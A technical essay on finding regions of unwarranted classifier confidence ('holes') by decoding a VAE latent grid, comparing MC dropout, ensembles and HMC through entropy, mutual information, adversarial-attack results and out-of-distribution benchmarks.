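A 50 by 50 grid has 2,500 points, so with 20 dropout passes per point the classifier runs 50,000 times. That is less computation than one round of training on MNIST, which requires a forward pass and a gradient calculation for each of 60,000 images. A deterministic network needs only 2,500 passes, and an ensemble of five dropout networks needs 250,000.

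### Training the autoencoder

The latent space has two dimensions so that a grid can cover it. Mukhoti and colleagues used 32 dimensions to generate digits, and a grid over that space would have more than four billion points even with only two values per dimension. However, two dimensions give the decoder little information about each digit, so it reproduces the digit less faithfully.

For each image, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean $\mu_d$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_d$ for each latent dimension $d$. During training, the decoder receives a random code drawn from this distribution and tries to reproduce the image. With $x_j$ for the brightness of pixel $j$ and $\hat x_j$ for the decoder's version of it, a common loss for one image is

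$$-\sum_j\big[x_j\log\hat x_j+(1-x_j)\log(1-\hat x_j)\big]+\frac12\sum_{d=1}^{2}\big(\mu_d^2+\sigma_d^2-1-\log\sigma_d^2\big)$$

The first sum penalises errors in the reproduced image. The second, which sets the scale of the latent space, is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and grows with the square of the code's distance from the centre. If the codes followed a standard Gaussian distribution exactly, about 1 in 90 would lie more than 3 from the centre and 1 in 3,000 more than 4. Real codes follow it only roughly, so plotting them before choosing the grid is worthwhile.

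Each training image's code is its mean, without the random draw, so its position on the map doesn't change from run to run. The autoencoder should learn from the same images as the classifier, because the distance to the nearest training code is a proxy for how unfamiliar an image is to the classifier. Comparisons between classifiers should use the same autoencoder, since otherwise a difference between two maps could come from the decoders.

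### Extent and spacing

A grid is better than random sampling here because codes drawn at random from the standard Gaussian rarely land far from the data. Of 2,500 such codes, about 28 would lie more than 3 units from the centre, and probably one or none would lie more than 4 units away.

Some common ways of plotting a latent space show little of the empty space around the data. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder, plots decoded digits on a grid spaced evenly in probability rather than distance. It takes evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and converts each to the latent value below which that fraction of the Gaussian lies. With 50 values per axis, at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, the outermost latent value is only 2.3. This suits a display of good digits, but it keeps the grid where training codes are common. Debian's *variational_autoencoder.py*,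 an example script for the Keras software library, instead uses 30 evenly spaced values from −4 to 4, which covers most of the data but leaves little empty space around it.

A grid can also extend too far. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021) tested a digit decoder on random codes with a standard deviation of 20, compared with 1 for the standard Gaussian. The decoder's uncertainty was almost always higher for these codes than for the codes of real digits. The strange images it produces at such distances are better evidence about the decoder than about the classifier.

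The ray argument gives another reason to stop earlier. Suppose the decoder is a ReLU network ending in a sigmoid, which squeezes each pixel into the range from 0 to 1. Far enough along a ray from the centre, the input to each pixel's sigmoid changes at a constant rate, so almost every pixel becomes fully black or white. The image and the classifier's prediction then stop changing, so extending the grid would only add near-copies of the images at its edge.

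The pseudocode extends the grid beyond the training codes by half their range on each side. If the codes lie between −4 and 4, the grid runs from −8 to 8, and roughly 2,000 of its 2,500 points fall outside the occupied area. A single stray code can stretch the grid, so it may help to ignore the most extreme codes when setting its limits. Gal and Smith do not state the extent or spacing of their own grid.

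Fifty points from −8 to 8 are 0.33 apart. A round hole always contains at least one grid point if its diameter is at least $\sqrt2$ times the spacing, here 0.46. The grid can miss a smaller hole, or a long, thin one of any length. Halving the spacing quadruples the number of points, so finding a hole's outline takes less computation if the fine grid is laid only around the confident points that the coarse grid found.

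### Decoding the points and querying the classifier

Decoded images must have the same pixel scale as the classifier's training images. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, but many classifiers are trained on pixels normalised by subtracting the mean, 0.1307, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.3081. If the decoded images skip this step when the classifier expects it, the map will show the effect of a preprocessing error.

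Decoded digits can also differ from real ones in contrast. Mukhoti and colleagues increased the contrast of their decoder's images and clipped the result to the valid range. They then compared pixel brightness in the MNIST training images and their reconstructions. In the real digits, 81.8% of pixels fell in the darkest twentieth of the range and 7.9% in the brightest twentieth, compared with 80.9% and 8.0% in the reconstructions. A further manual adjustment more than halved the remaining difference between the two distributions.

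They also ran their classifiers on the reconstructed digits and counted how many received the right label. The same check is useful before drawing a map. If a classifier is much less confident on reconstructed digits than on the originals, the decoder probably lowers the classifier's confidence on the grid too, and the map will show too few holes.

More dropout passes reduce noise but require more computation. Smith and Gal used 20 passes in an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. Możejko, Susik and Karczewski (2018), in *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, used 50 when they repeated the latent-space map on MNIST.

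Suppose that every pass gives one digit a probability of almost exactly 1, and that this digit is a 2 in 85% of passes and another digit in the rest. With unlimited passes the confidence would be 0.85, which is below the threshold of 0.9. But an average over 20 passes exceeds 0.9 in about 18% of cases, an average over 50 in 11%, and an average over 200 in fewer than 2%. A sensible approach is therefore to run 20 passes on the whole grid and then 200 new ones on the far points that appear confident. The first 20 passes should be left out of the second average because selecting points by their results favours those that appeared confident by chance.

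Using few passes also biases MI downwards, because a small sample tends to miss rare predictions that differ from the rest. If each pass assigns all its probability to a single digit, and the passes are split between two digits, 20 passes underestimate MI by about 0.04 bits on average.

Dropout adds visible speckle if each grid point gets its own random choice of dropped units. Using the same 20 choices for every point prevents this, because neighbouring points then get their predictions from the same 20 thinned networks.

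### Entropy, mutual information and confidence

The choice of uncertainty measure determines which points the search returns. Smith and Gal compared entropy and MI by gradually changing one digit into another in two ways. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be images of different digits, $z_A$ and $z_B$ their codes, and $g$ the decoder. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two sequences of images are

$$(1-t)\,x_A+t\,x_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad g\big((1-t)\,z_A+t\,z_B\big)$$

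Interpolating between two images in pixel space fades one out while the other fades in, so the halfway image shows two faint digits on top of each other. Interpolating in latent space produces a single shape that turns from one digit into the other, and halfway it may look like a digit that could be either a 1 or a 7.

Entropy was high in both sequences wherever the class was ambiguous. MI rose to a clear peak in the pixel sequence but stayed roughly constant in the latent one. Smith and Gal then took 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes and measured both quantities at the halfway point between each pair. MI again distinguished the two kinds of images, but entropy did not.

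They conclude that MI is high for images unlike the training data, while entropy is also high for ambiguous images that resemble it. This assumes that the decoder's intermediate shapes resemble real digits. The faded images also differ from the decoded ones in brightness. Halfway through a fade, any stroke that belongs to only one of the digits has half its original brightness, which is unusual in MNIST. These grey strokes may have raised the dropout network's MI more than the overlapping shapes did. Either way, the faded images are unlike the training data, so a higher MI is appropriate.

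The maps of the latent space show the same pattern, with MI low everywhere close to the training codes and entropy high between the clusters of different digits. MI is therefore the better choice for detecting unfamiliar images without raising alarms on ambiguous digits.

Searching for holes means looking for low values, but low MI does not imply confidence. Smith and Gal's maps show distant regions with low MI and high entropy. This may happen because predictions there revert to the average prediction, as Kang and colleagues describe. Dropout passes that all revert to it agree with each other, which makes MI low.

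| Region of the map | Confidence | Entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cluster of one digit | high | low | low |
| Between two clusters | low | high | low |
| Far away, sampled models contradict each other | low | high | high |
| Far away, sampled models are unsure in the same way | low | high | low |
| Far away, sampled models agree on one digit (a hole) | high | low | low |

MI is low in four of these five regions. Restricting the search to distant points leaves two regions with low MI, only one of which is a hole.

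Low entropy does not have this problem. Entropy is the average of $-\log_2\bar p_c$ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of these values, which belongs to the most likely class. It follows that

$$\max_c\bar p_c\ge 2^{-H[\bar p]}$$

For example, an entropy below 0.15 bits guarantees a confidence above 0.9. A search can therefore use either confidence or entropy. MI is then useful for checking whether the sampled models disagree on the remaining points.

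Mukhoti and colleagues used low MI for the opposite purpose, to find ambiguous digits. They decoded codes from the populated part of the latent space, kept the images with an MI of at most 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) in an ensemble of five networks, and sorted them by entropy. Close to the data, low MI and high entropy usually indicate an ambiguous digit. The filter was imperfect even there, because images decoded from random codes passed the same MI test as images decoded from mixtures of real digits' codes but looked much worse.

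How the map is coloured also matters. Możejko and colleagues ranked all the uncertainty values on their map, divided them into 400 equal bins and shaded the bins from black for the least uncertain to white for the most. They did this to compare the entropy of MC dropout with their own measure, which adds a constant input to the softmax and uses that input's share of the probability as the uncertainty. Both methods failed to flag the images from the lower left corner of the latent space as uncertain.

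This is useful evidence from a separate group that a latent grid can reveal images that an uncertainty measure misses. But shading by rank hides the values, so the map always has black areas, even if the classifier is uncertain everywhere. The black corner had low entropy compared with the rest of the map, but the network's confidence there may not have been above 0.9. A map meant to show holes should colour each point by its confidence or entropy, using the same scale for every model.

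### Choosing thresholds and measuring the hole rate

Gal and Smith sort points by distance but don't set a cutoff for "far". Sorting is enough to find examples, but counting holes requires thresholds for both distance and confidence. Held-out digits, which neither the classifier nor the autoencoder was trained on, can provide both thresholds.

To set a distance threshold, one can encode the held-out digits, measure how far each lies from its nearest training code, and treat the distance that 99.9% of them stay within as the normal limit for a digit. With 60,000 training codes, this limit is small. If the codes followed a standard Gaussian, 1 in 1,000 would lie more than 3.7 from the centre, and at that radius the nearest training code is typically about 0.16 away. Because this is only half the spacing of the example grid, and a point just outside the data may still decode into a decent digit,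 a more cautious threshold is five times the limit, or about 0.8. The factor of five is arbitrary, so it is best to repeat the count with two or three different factors.

The usual confidence threshold of 0.9 is easy to understand but can make comparisons between networks unfair. One network might have a confidence above 0.9 on 99% of held-out digits and another on only 90%. The second would appear to have fewer holes partly because it is less confident about everything. Instead, one can give each network its own threshold, set so that 95% of held-out digits exceed it. A hole is then a region of unfamiliar images that would pass a filter that accepts 95% of ordinary digits. If the filter uses MI or another measure, one should set that measure's threshold in the same way and also require points in a hole to pass it.

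With both thresholds in place, a single number can summarise the map:

$$\text{hole rate}=\frac{\text{number of far grid points above the confidence threshold}}{\text{number of far grid points}}$$

Neither of the 2018 papers reports such a number. Both offer only a visual comparison of maps, which makes it hard to judge how much smaller one model's holes are than another's.

This invented example uses a grid of 5 by 5 points, running from −4 to 4 in steps of 2. The training codes lie within 3 of the centre, so the nine inner points are among them and the 16 border points are far from them. The numbers in the table are confidences.

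| | $z_1=-4$ | $-2$ | $0$ | $2$ | $4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_2=4$ | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| $z_2=2$ | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| $z_2=0$ | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| $z_2=-2$ | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| $z_2=-4$ | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

With a threshold of 0.9, four of the 16 border points are confident, so the hole rate is 25%. Three are neighbours in the upper right corner and probably belong to one hole. The fourth is alone in the lower left. The confidence of 0.52 at the centre is no cause for concern, because that point lies between clusters and decodes into an ambiguous digit.

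The next table lists six of the border points, again with invented values, from the farthest to the nearest.

| Point | Distance to nearest code | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, −4) | 2.8 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| (4, 4) | 2.7 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| (−4, 4) | 2.7 | 0.35 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| (4, −4) | 2.6 | 0.42 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| (4, 2) | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
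| (2, 4) | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

A search for MI below 0.25 bits would return every point here except (4, −4). The lowest MI is at (−4, 4), where the classifier's confidence is only 0.35. Also requiring high confidence removes that point and leaves the four real candidates.

When confident points are listed by distance, the farthest come from the corners of the grid, because a square's corners are farthest from its centre. Neighbouring points decode into similar images, so someone who inspects only the top of the list may see ten near-copies of the same one. It is better to group adjacent confident points into regions and look at a few images from each.

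The hole rate depends on the extent of the grid. If the example grid ran from −6 to 6, it would have 24 more far points. If both holes continued outwards and covered eight of these, the hole rate would rise from 25% to 30% without any change in the classifier. Comparisons between models are therefore valid only on the same grid with the same decoder.

The rate is a share of the area in latent space, not the chance that the classifier in use will make a confident prediction on an unfamiliar image. A 50 by 50 grid may have 2,000 far points, but these are not independent observations, since neighbouring points usually get similar predictions. Measuring how much the rate varies by chance requires retraining the classifier from several sets of random starting weights and redrawing the map each time.

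### The test of the search in 2018

Gal and Smith compared their search with the fast gradient method on a dropout network trained on MNIST. The fast gradient method computes how the loss changes with each pixel and shifts all the pixels in a single step, so it needs gradients, while the grid search does not. They counted an attempt as a success if the network gave the resulting garbage image a class probability above 0.9. The success rate was 0.76 for the latent-space search and 0.60 for the gradient method.

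They note that the sample was small, at 15 generated images. A rate of 0.60 is nine successes out of 15, but no whole number of successes out of 15 gives 0.76, since 11 gives 0.73 and 12 gives 0.80. The 0.76 figure may be an average over several runs or come from a different number of images, such as 19 successes out of 25.

With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) is about 0.48 to 0.89 for 11 successes out of 15, and about 0.36 to 0.80 for nine out of 15. If both methods were equally likely to succeed and produced 20 successes in 30 attempts between them, their success counts would differ by at least two about 70% of the time. Detecting a true difference between success rates of 0.76 and 0.60 with a probability of 80% would take about 130 images per method. A 50 by 50 grid could supply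 that many if its holes were large enough, though many of the images would resemble each other.

The success rate also depends on how the search selects its points. It picks them for low MI, so many of its failures are probably images on which the dropout passes agreed but were not confident. If the search had also checked confidence, nearly every image it returned would have counted as a success, with the exceptions caused by noise between passes. The figure of 0.76 therefore does not measure how much of the latent space is holes. The comparison is also undemanding, because gradient methods that take many small steps are usually much stronger than those that take a single step.

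Gal and Smith illustrate the holes with three garbage images, which they describe as cherry-picked. Smith and Gal say the smear that their network classified as a 2 is typical, but they do not report how many images they examined. Such examples prove that holes exist in these networks, but they don't show how common holes are or whether most confident far points decode into nonsense. To find out, one could pick 50 of those points at random and show the decoded images to people who don't know the classifier's answers. If people recognised a digit in 20 of the images, the points behind those images would not belong to holes, however far they lay from the nearest training code.

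## What the maps show for deterministic networks, dropout and ensembles

Gal and Smith drew the same kind of digit map for a single dropout network, a dropout ensemble, HMC and a deterministic model. Lighter shades show higher MI. Smith and Gal had already published such maps for one dropout network and a small dropout ensemble.

Most comparisons between the maps are visual and don't include hole rates, and neither paper shows how much a map changes after retraining. A dark area far from the digits may be a hole, but confirming this requires checking the classifier's confidence there.

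### One dropout network

The map of a single dropout network looks reasonable close to the training digits. MI is low among them and rises near the edge of the area they occupy. Farther out, MI drops again over large areas, and in parts of these areas the network is very confident about images that Smith and Gal describe as essentially nonsense.

The MI map alone exaggerates the holes. The entropy map of the same network shows uncertain predictions in large parts of the MI map's dark areas. The papers include no entropy maps for the dropout ensemble or the deterministic model, so readers cannot make the same check for those models.

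For a comparison that relies less on visual judgment, Gal and Smith plotted the MI of the dropout network against the MI of HMC for every grid point. The two are correlated, but at some points dropout has an MI of zero and HMC does not. At these points, different weights that fit the training data give different predictions, but all the dropout passes give the same prediction.

The plot does not show whether the passes agree on a confident prediction, but the three garbage images described earlier prove that at least some of these points are holes. Poor training does not explain them, because the dropout network classified more than 99% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

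### Several dropout networks pooled

Smith and Gal found that even a small dropout ensemble "qualitatively" improved the map, with some dark areas far from the digits turning lighter. Gal and Smith repeated the comparison with HMC for such an ensemble. At most of the points where HMC had high MI and the single dropout network had little, the ensemble had higher MI than the single network, which means that its predictions disagreed with each other there too. They conclude that combining dropout networks fixes the holes "to a certain extent", and some dark areas remain on their map.

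Some upward shift was bound to happen. Suppose that an ensemble has $M$ dropout networks, each with the same number of passes. Write $\bar p_m$ for the average prediction of network $m$, $\mathrm{MI}_m$ for its own MI, and $\bar p$ for the average over all the networks. The MI of the pooled passes is then

$$\mathrm{MI}_{\text{pooled}}=\Big(H[\bar p]-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[\bar p_m]\Big)+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{MI}_m$$

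The term in brackets measures how much the networks disagree and is never negative, so the pooled MI at any point is at least the average MI of the separate networks. For example, if one network assigns probability 1 to a smear being a 2 and another assigns probability 1 to it being a 7, each has an MI of zero but the pair has an MI of 1 bit. If both assign probability 1 to it being a 2, the pooled MI is zero and the hole remains.

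Pooling can also raise MI on real digits, because the same formula applies to them. A lighter map is therefore an improvement only if MI rises more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. The comparison with HMC suggests that it does, since the rise was concentrated at points where HMC was uncertain. Neither paper tested this with thresholds set on held-out digits.

### Deterministic networks and ensembles

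Neither paper maps the entropy or confidence of a single deterministic network. Gal and Smith show a map labelled "deterministic NN MI" and point out large gaps in it, but the label is incomplete, because a single deterministic network has zero MI everywhere. Their main text describes the uncertainty of the "equivalent *Deterministic* model ensemble", which can have non-zero MI because its members can disagree, so the map must show a deterministic ensemble.

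According to Gal and Smith, this ensemble has more and larger holes than the dropout ensemble. They don't say how many networks each map uses, which matters because the MI of $M$ predictions cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits. For example, four deterministic networks can reach at most 2 bits, while four dropout networks with 20 passes each give 80 predictions, enough for the MI to reach the ten-class maximum of 3.32 bits.

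The formula for pooled MI gives another reason to expect a darker map for the deterministic ensemble. Every $\mathrm{MI}_m$ is zero in that ensemble, so only the disagreement between networks is left. If the dropout networks had the same average predictions as the deterministic ones, the dropout ensemble would have an MI at least as high everywhere, but its confidence would be the same. The difference in MI would therefore not mean that it had fewer confident points. A map of confidence would show whether the deterministic ensemble has more holes.

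The paper explicitly compares the deterministic ensemble only with the dropout ensemble. It does not rank the deterministic ensemble against a single dropout network, so it does not support a ranking of all three.

### Maps from other groups

Pop and Fulop (2018) repeated the digit map in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*. In active learning, a model repeatedly selects the images it is most uncertain about, receives their labels and trains again. Their models ended up with 1,000 labelled digits instead of the usual 60,000. They mapped entropy, MI and the variation ratio (one minus the confidence) for a single dropout network with 100 passes. The maps had large black regions beyond the digits, and they concluded that the network was unrealistically confident there.

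They then pooled three dropout networks and reported that the "black holes" disappeared. This supports the Oxford result, but the two maps differ in their training data as well as in the number of networks. Each model chose its own training images, and the single network's selection was heavily skewed towards certain digits, so some of the improvement may come from better data.

Pop and Fulop also tested their models on 2,000 images from notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many fonts. The MI of the single dropout network ranged from very low to very high. The dropout ensemble's MI was much lower overall and varied less. Pooling alone cannot lower the average MI of a fixed set of networks, so the different training images probably also contributed to this gap.

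The dropout ensemble also had a lower MI on the letters than a deterministic ensemble of three networks. This is in tension with the Oxford maps, where the deterministic ensemble had the larger holes. Pop and Fulop consider the dropout ensemble's uncertainty more meaningful because its accuracy on the letters fell as MI rose, but this accuracy is hard to interpret because a digit classifier has no correct answer for a letter. Both findings can be true, since an ensemble can have a lower average MI and still have fewer points with an MI near zero. Letters also differ from decoded smears. Even so, the claim that dropout ensembles have smaller holes than deterministic ones rests on a single map, and the only related test found a difference in the opposite direction.

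Możejko and colleagues, the third group to draw the map, compared MC dropout with their inhibited softmax, which needs only one pass through a single network. Both methods rated the images from the lower left corner of the latent space among the least uncertain, and both gave low uncertainty where the codes of two digit classes overlap. Because the methods compute uncertainty in very different ways, Możejko and colleagues suggested that some images are hard for any recent uncertainty measure to detect.

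If so, switching measures may not remove holes, but one corner of one map, shaded only by rank, is weak evidence for this. Możejko and colleagues also did not draw the map for an ensemble, so we don't know whether separately trained networks would have disagreed about these images.

### Adversarial attacks on the same model types

The numerical comparisons in the Oxford papers come from adversarial attacks, not from the maps. Gal and Smith attacked a single dropout network and an ensemble of four with the momentum iterative method, which changes an image in many small steps, each partly following the direction of earlier steps. They counted how often the attack changed the predicted label of an MNIST digit and averaged the counts over five repetitions.

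| Largest change per pixel | One dropout network | Four dropout networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 0.175 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The standard deviations were at most 0.02, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. But pooling helped less against stronger attacks. It prevented about 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded at the smaller perturbation and 13% at the larger one, where nearly four in five attacks still worked.

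They also trained VGG13, a convolutional network, to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using Concrete dropout, a variant that learns how often to drop units. They then measured how well MI separated attacked photographs from others. The AUROC was 0.63 for a single network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five. For photographs whose label the attack changed, it was 0.61 and 0.74.

The text attributes these results to the fast gradient method with a maximum change of 0.2, but the table's caption attributes them to the momentum iterative method, so it is unclear which attack was used. The comparison between one network and five is still informative if both were tested with the same attack. The absolute figures are hard to compare with those from other papers because the two attacks differ in strength.

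Smith and Gal measured the uncertainty of a single network with and without dropout on the same cats-and-dogs task. They used a pre-trained ResNet with dropout near its output and kept the weights the same in both cases. With dropout off, the network is deterministic. The table shows the AUC for detecting attacked photographs at the smaller of two perturbation sizes.

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | MI, dropout on |
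|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Fast gradient method | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that attacked photographs tended to have lower entropy than ordinary ones, so anyone relying on entropy would have trusted the attacked photographs more, whether dropout was on or off. MI did better, but it is available only with dropout. Smith and Gal conclude that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones, but in this experiment the attacks changed the label more often with dropout on. The basic iterative method succeeded 90% of the time with dropout and 76% without.

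None of these experiments measures holes. The attacks change a real image only slightly, while a hole consists of images far from the training data. An attack also succeeds whenever the label changes, even if the new prediction has a confidence of 0.4, which is too low to count as a hole. The detection AUC depends on how MI ranks the images that the attack produced, so a model could detect nearly all of them and still be confident about smears elsewhere. The results fit the idea that separately trained dropout networks share fewer gaps, but an ensemble could also resist attacks because one small change has to mislead several networks at once.

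### Benchmarks with unfamiliar images

Researchers more often compare dropout and ensembles by testing them on a whole dataset of unfamiliar images. In 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on notMNIST letters. As the number of ensemble members and dropout passes increased, the entropy of the predictions on letters rose much faster for the ensemble than for dropout. With dropout, a cluster of letters kept an entropy near zero, meaning the network made confident predictions on images outside its training classes. The same happened with networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

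The next test mixed digits with letters and kept only predictions above a chosen confidence. Dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds because it still made confident predictions on letters, while the ensemble was much more robust. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which is reasonable because it looks like a 1, and shows that an image from another dataset isn't always far from the training data.

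Możejko and colleagues found a smaller gap between dropout and ensembles in another early comparison, which used 50 dropout passes, an ensemble of five networks, and entropy as the uncertainty measure for both. The AUROC for separating MNIST digits from notMNIST letters was 0.974 for dropout, 0.979 for the ensemble and 0.956 for an ordinary network. With handwritten characters from many alphabets in place of the letters, dropout and the ensemble tied at 0.977. A dropout network can therefore score almost as well as an ensemble on a benchmark and still have holes, since letters cover only a small part of the space of unfamiliar images. The ensemble's lead was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, where it scored 0.946 and dropout scored 0.927.

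Ensembles still rank above MC dropout in the 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, which rates deterministic ensembles "high" and MC dropout "medium" for detecting unfamiliar inputs. "Medium" means clearly better than the confidence of an ordinary network but worse than an ensemble. They caution that the ratings are qualitative and draw on studies with different networks and datasets. A 2019 benchmark is a main source for both methods. They also note that the lead of ensembles shrinks once the individual members are well calibrated.

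In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compare the methods directly. They trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, used house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar images, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They also tested BatchEnsemble, which needs fewer computing resources and whose members share one set of weights, differing only by small adjustments. Disagreement in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to MI.

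| Model | Entropy on CIFAR-10 | Entropy on SVHN | Disagreement on SVHN | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.073 | 0.480 | none | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 0.120 | 0.608 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deterministic ensemble | 0.136 | 0.829 | 0.277 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.088 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.888 |

Dropout made the network more uncertain about house numbers, but also about ordinary test photographs, and detection did not improve. Its AUROC was slightly below the single network's, but within the margin of error. Dropout therefore did worse than the survey's "medium" would suggest. The ensemble raised entropy much more on the house numbers than on the ordinary photographs, and it clearly outperformed dropout. At a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate was 20% for the ensemble and 32% for both dropout and the single network.

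BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and its results were close to those of a single network. When Zamyatin and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, they also found that BatchEnsemble members gave nearly identical predictions, including on unfamiliar images, while separately trained networks often disagreed. So the evidence that ensembles cover holes doesn't necessarily apply to every ensemble method.

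The ranking also holds in a task where the network labels every pixel. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared ensembles of four networks to dropout with ten passes on MUAD, a dataset of road scenes. The ensembles did best on most measures, including those for detecting unfamiliar content.

*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found an exception in classifiers of brain signals that people produce while imagining movements. MC dropout beat every other method tested, with an average detection score 0.057 higher than that of ensembles. Ensembles scored only 0.014 higher than the plain softmax, and the difference was not statistically significant. Brain signals are noisy and differ greatly from images, and the result is a good reason to test both dropout and ensembles on the data at hand.

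*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) also questions whether ensembles should be the default. It compares dropout with an ensemble of ten networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. The ensemble was more accurate, but dropout needed only one training run, and its uncertainty bands contained the simulated outcome in all five held-out tests. These results are less directly relevant to holes in classifiers, because the networks predict continuous quantities and the paper describes the range of designs as smooth and low-dimensional.

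These benchmarks make it more plausible that separately trained networks disagree in many places where the passes of a single dropout network agree, but none of them locates a hole or measures its size. The table combines the benchmark results with the evidence from the maps.

| Model type | Measures available | Gaps seen on digit maps | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic network | Confidence and entropy; MI is always zero | No map of an ordinary network; inhibited softmax missed one corner | Weak: Możejko and colleagues shaded their one map by rank |
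| Single dropout network | Confidence, entropy and MI | Large dark areas far from the digits, some of them confirmed holes | Strong that holes exist, with dark areas on maps from three groups; no measurement of their extent |
| Dropout ensemble | Confidence, entropy and MI | Fewer than for one dropout network, but some remain | Moderate: visual comparisons, plus the plot against HMC by Gal and Smith |
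| Deterministic ensemble | Confidence, entropy and MI | Larger than for the dropout ensemble; not ranked against one dropout network | Weak for the map: one visual comparison, in tension with the letter test by Pop and Fulop; benchmarks mostly favour it over one dropout network |

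## Why dropout leaves holes and separately trained models close some

Smith and Gal suspected that the passes of a dropout network can agree about a meaningless image because they all come from one training run. They thought dropout shows how predictions change when one good set of weights varies a little, but leaves out other sets that fit the training images just as well and might classify the meaningless image differently.

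### One solution or several

Smith and Gal treat dropout as a form of *variational inference*. This method replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ over the weights, and training brings $q$ as close to the posterior as it can. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here in bits:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(w)\,\log_2\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\,dw$$

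The factor $q(w)$ makes this measure asymmetric. The penalty is large when $q$ includes weights that have little or no probability under the posterior, because the logarithm is large there. Weights that are probable under the posterior but left out of $q$ add nothing to the integral, because $q(w)$ is zero there.

Suppose, for example, that the possible weights fall into three neighbouring regions and the posterior puts almost all its probability in the two outer ones. If $q$ has to be a single lump, it can cover both outer regions only by covering the middle one too.

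| | Left | Middle | Right | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | |
| $q$ on one side | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $q$ across all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.40 |

Training favors the one-sided approximation, although it misses half of the posterior. If networks on the left classify a smear as a 2 and networks on the right classify it as a 7, every sample from this $q$ predicts a 2, and MI is zero. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the formula would favor the wide approximation, whose divergence would be 0.57 bits, while that of the one-sided approximation would be infinite. Smith and Gal add that the dropout distribution may be too simple to represent the whole posterior.

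They proposed pooling several dropout networks with different starting weights, assuming that separate training runs end up at different peaks of the posterior. Later work supports this assumption. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compared the predictions of many networks and found that random starting weights lead to entirely different solutions. Networks sampled around a single solution made similar predictions, even when their weights differed a lot. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), ensemble members reliably end up in different basins, separate regions of weight space where the loss is low.

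The networks in an ensemble have to be trained separately from the beginning. It takes less compute to train one network part of the way, copy it, and continue each copy with the data in a different order. But Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that the copies disagree less the later they branch off, and that this drop follows a power law. Snapshots from the end of one run are therefore a poor substitute for separate networks.

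Smith and Gal warn that an ensemble isn't guaranteed to match the true posterior. It does so only if the posterior consists of many peaks of about equal weight and training reaches each of them about equally often. If one of two peaks held 90% of the posterior and training found each peak half the time, the ensemble would give the smaller peak five times its true weight. To close a hole, though, an ensemble only needs some members to classify the smear differently from the rest.

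### Between two clusters of data

Dropout's shortage of uncertainty can be proved in one simple case. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single numerical output, where dropout removes hidden units but not inputs. Their Theorem 2 states that the variance of the output across dropout passes is a convex function of the input. Between any two points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them, so the variance between two clusters of data cannot exceed the larger of its values at the clusters.

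The proof is short. The output of such a network is

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i\max(0,a_i(x))$$

where $a_i(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and stays the same in every pass. Dropout independently sets each $w_i$ to zero or leaves it in place. Because the $w_i$ are independent, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2$$

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upwards on the other, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex.

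If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 anywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot change this. The argument requires units to be dropped independently, because correlated weights could add negative terms and let the standard deviation rise between the clusters.

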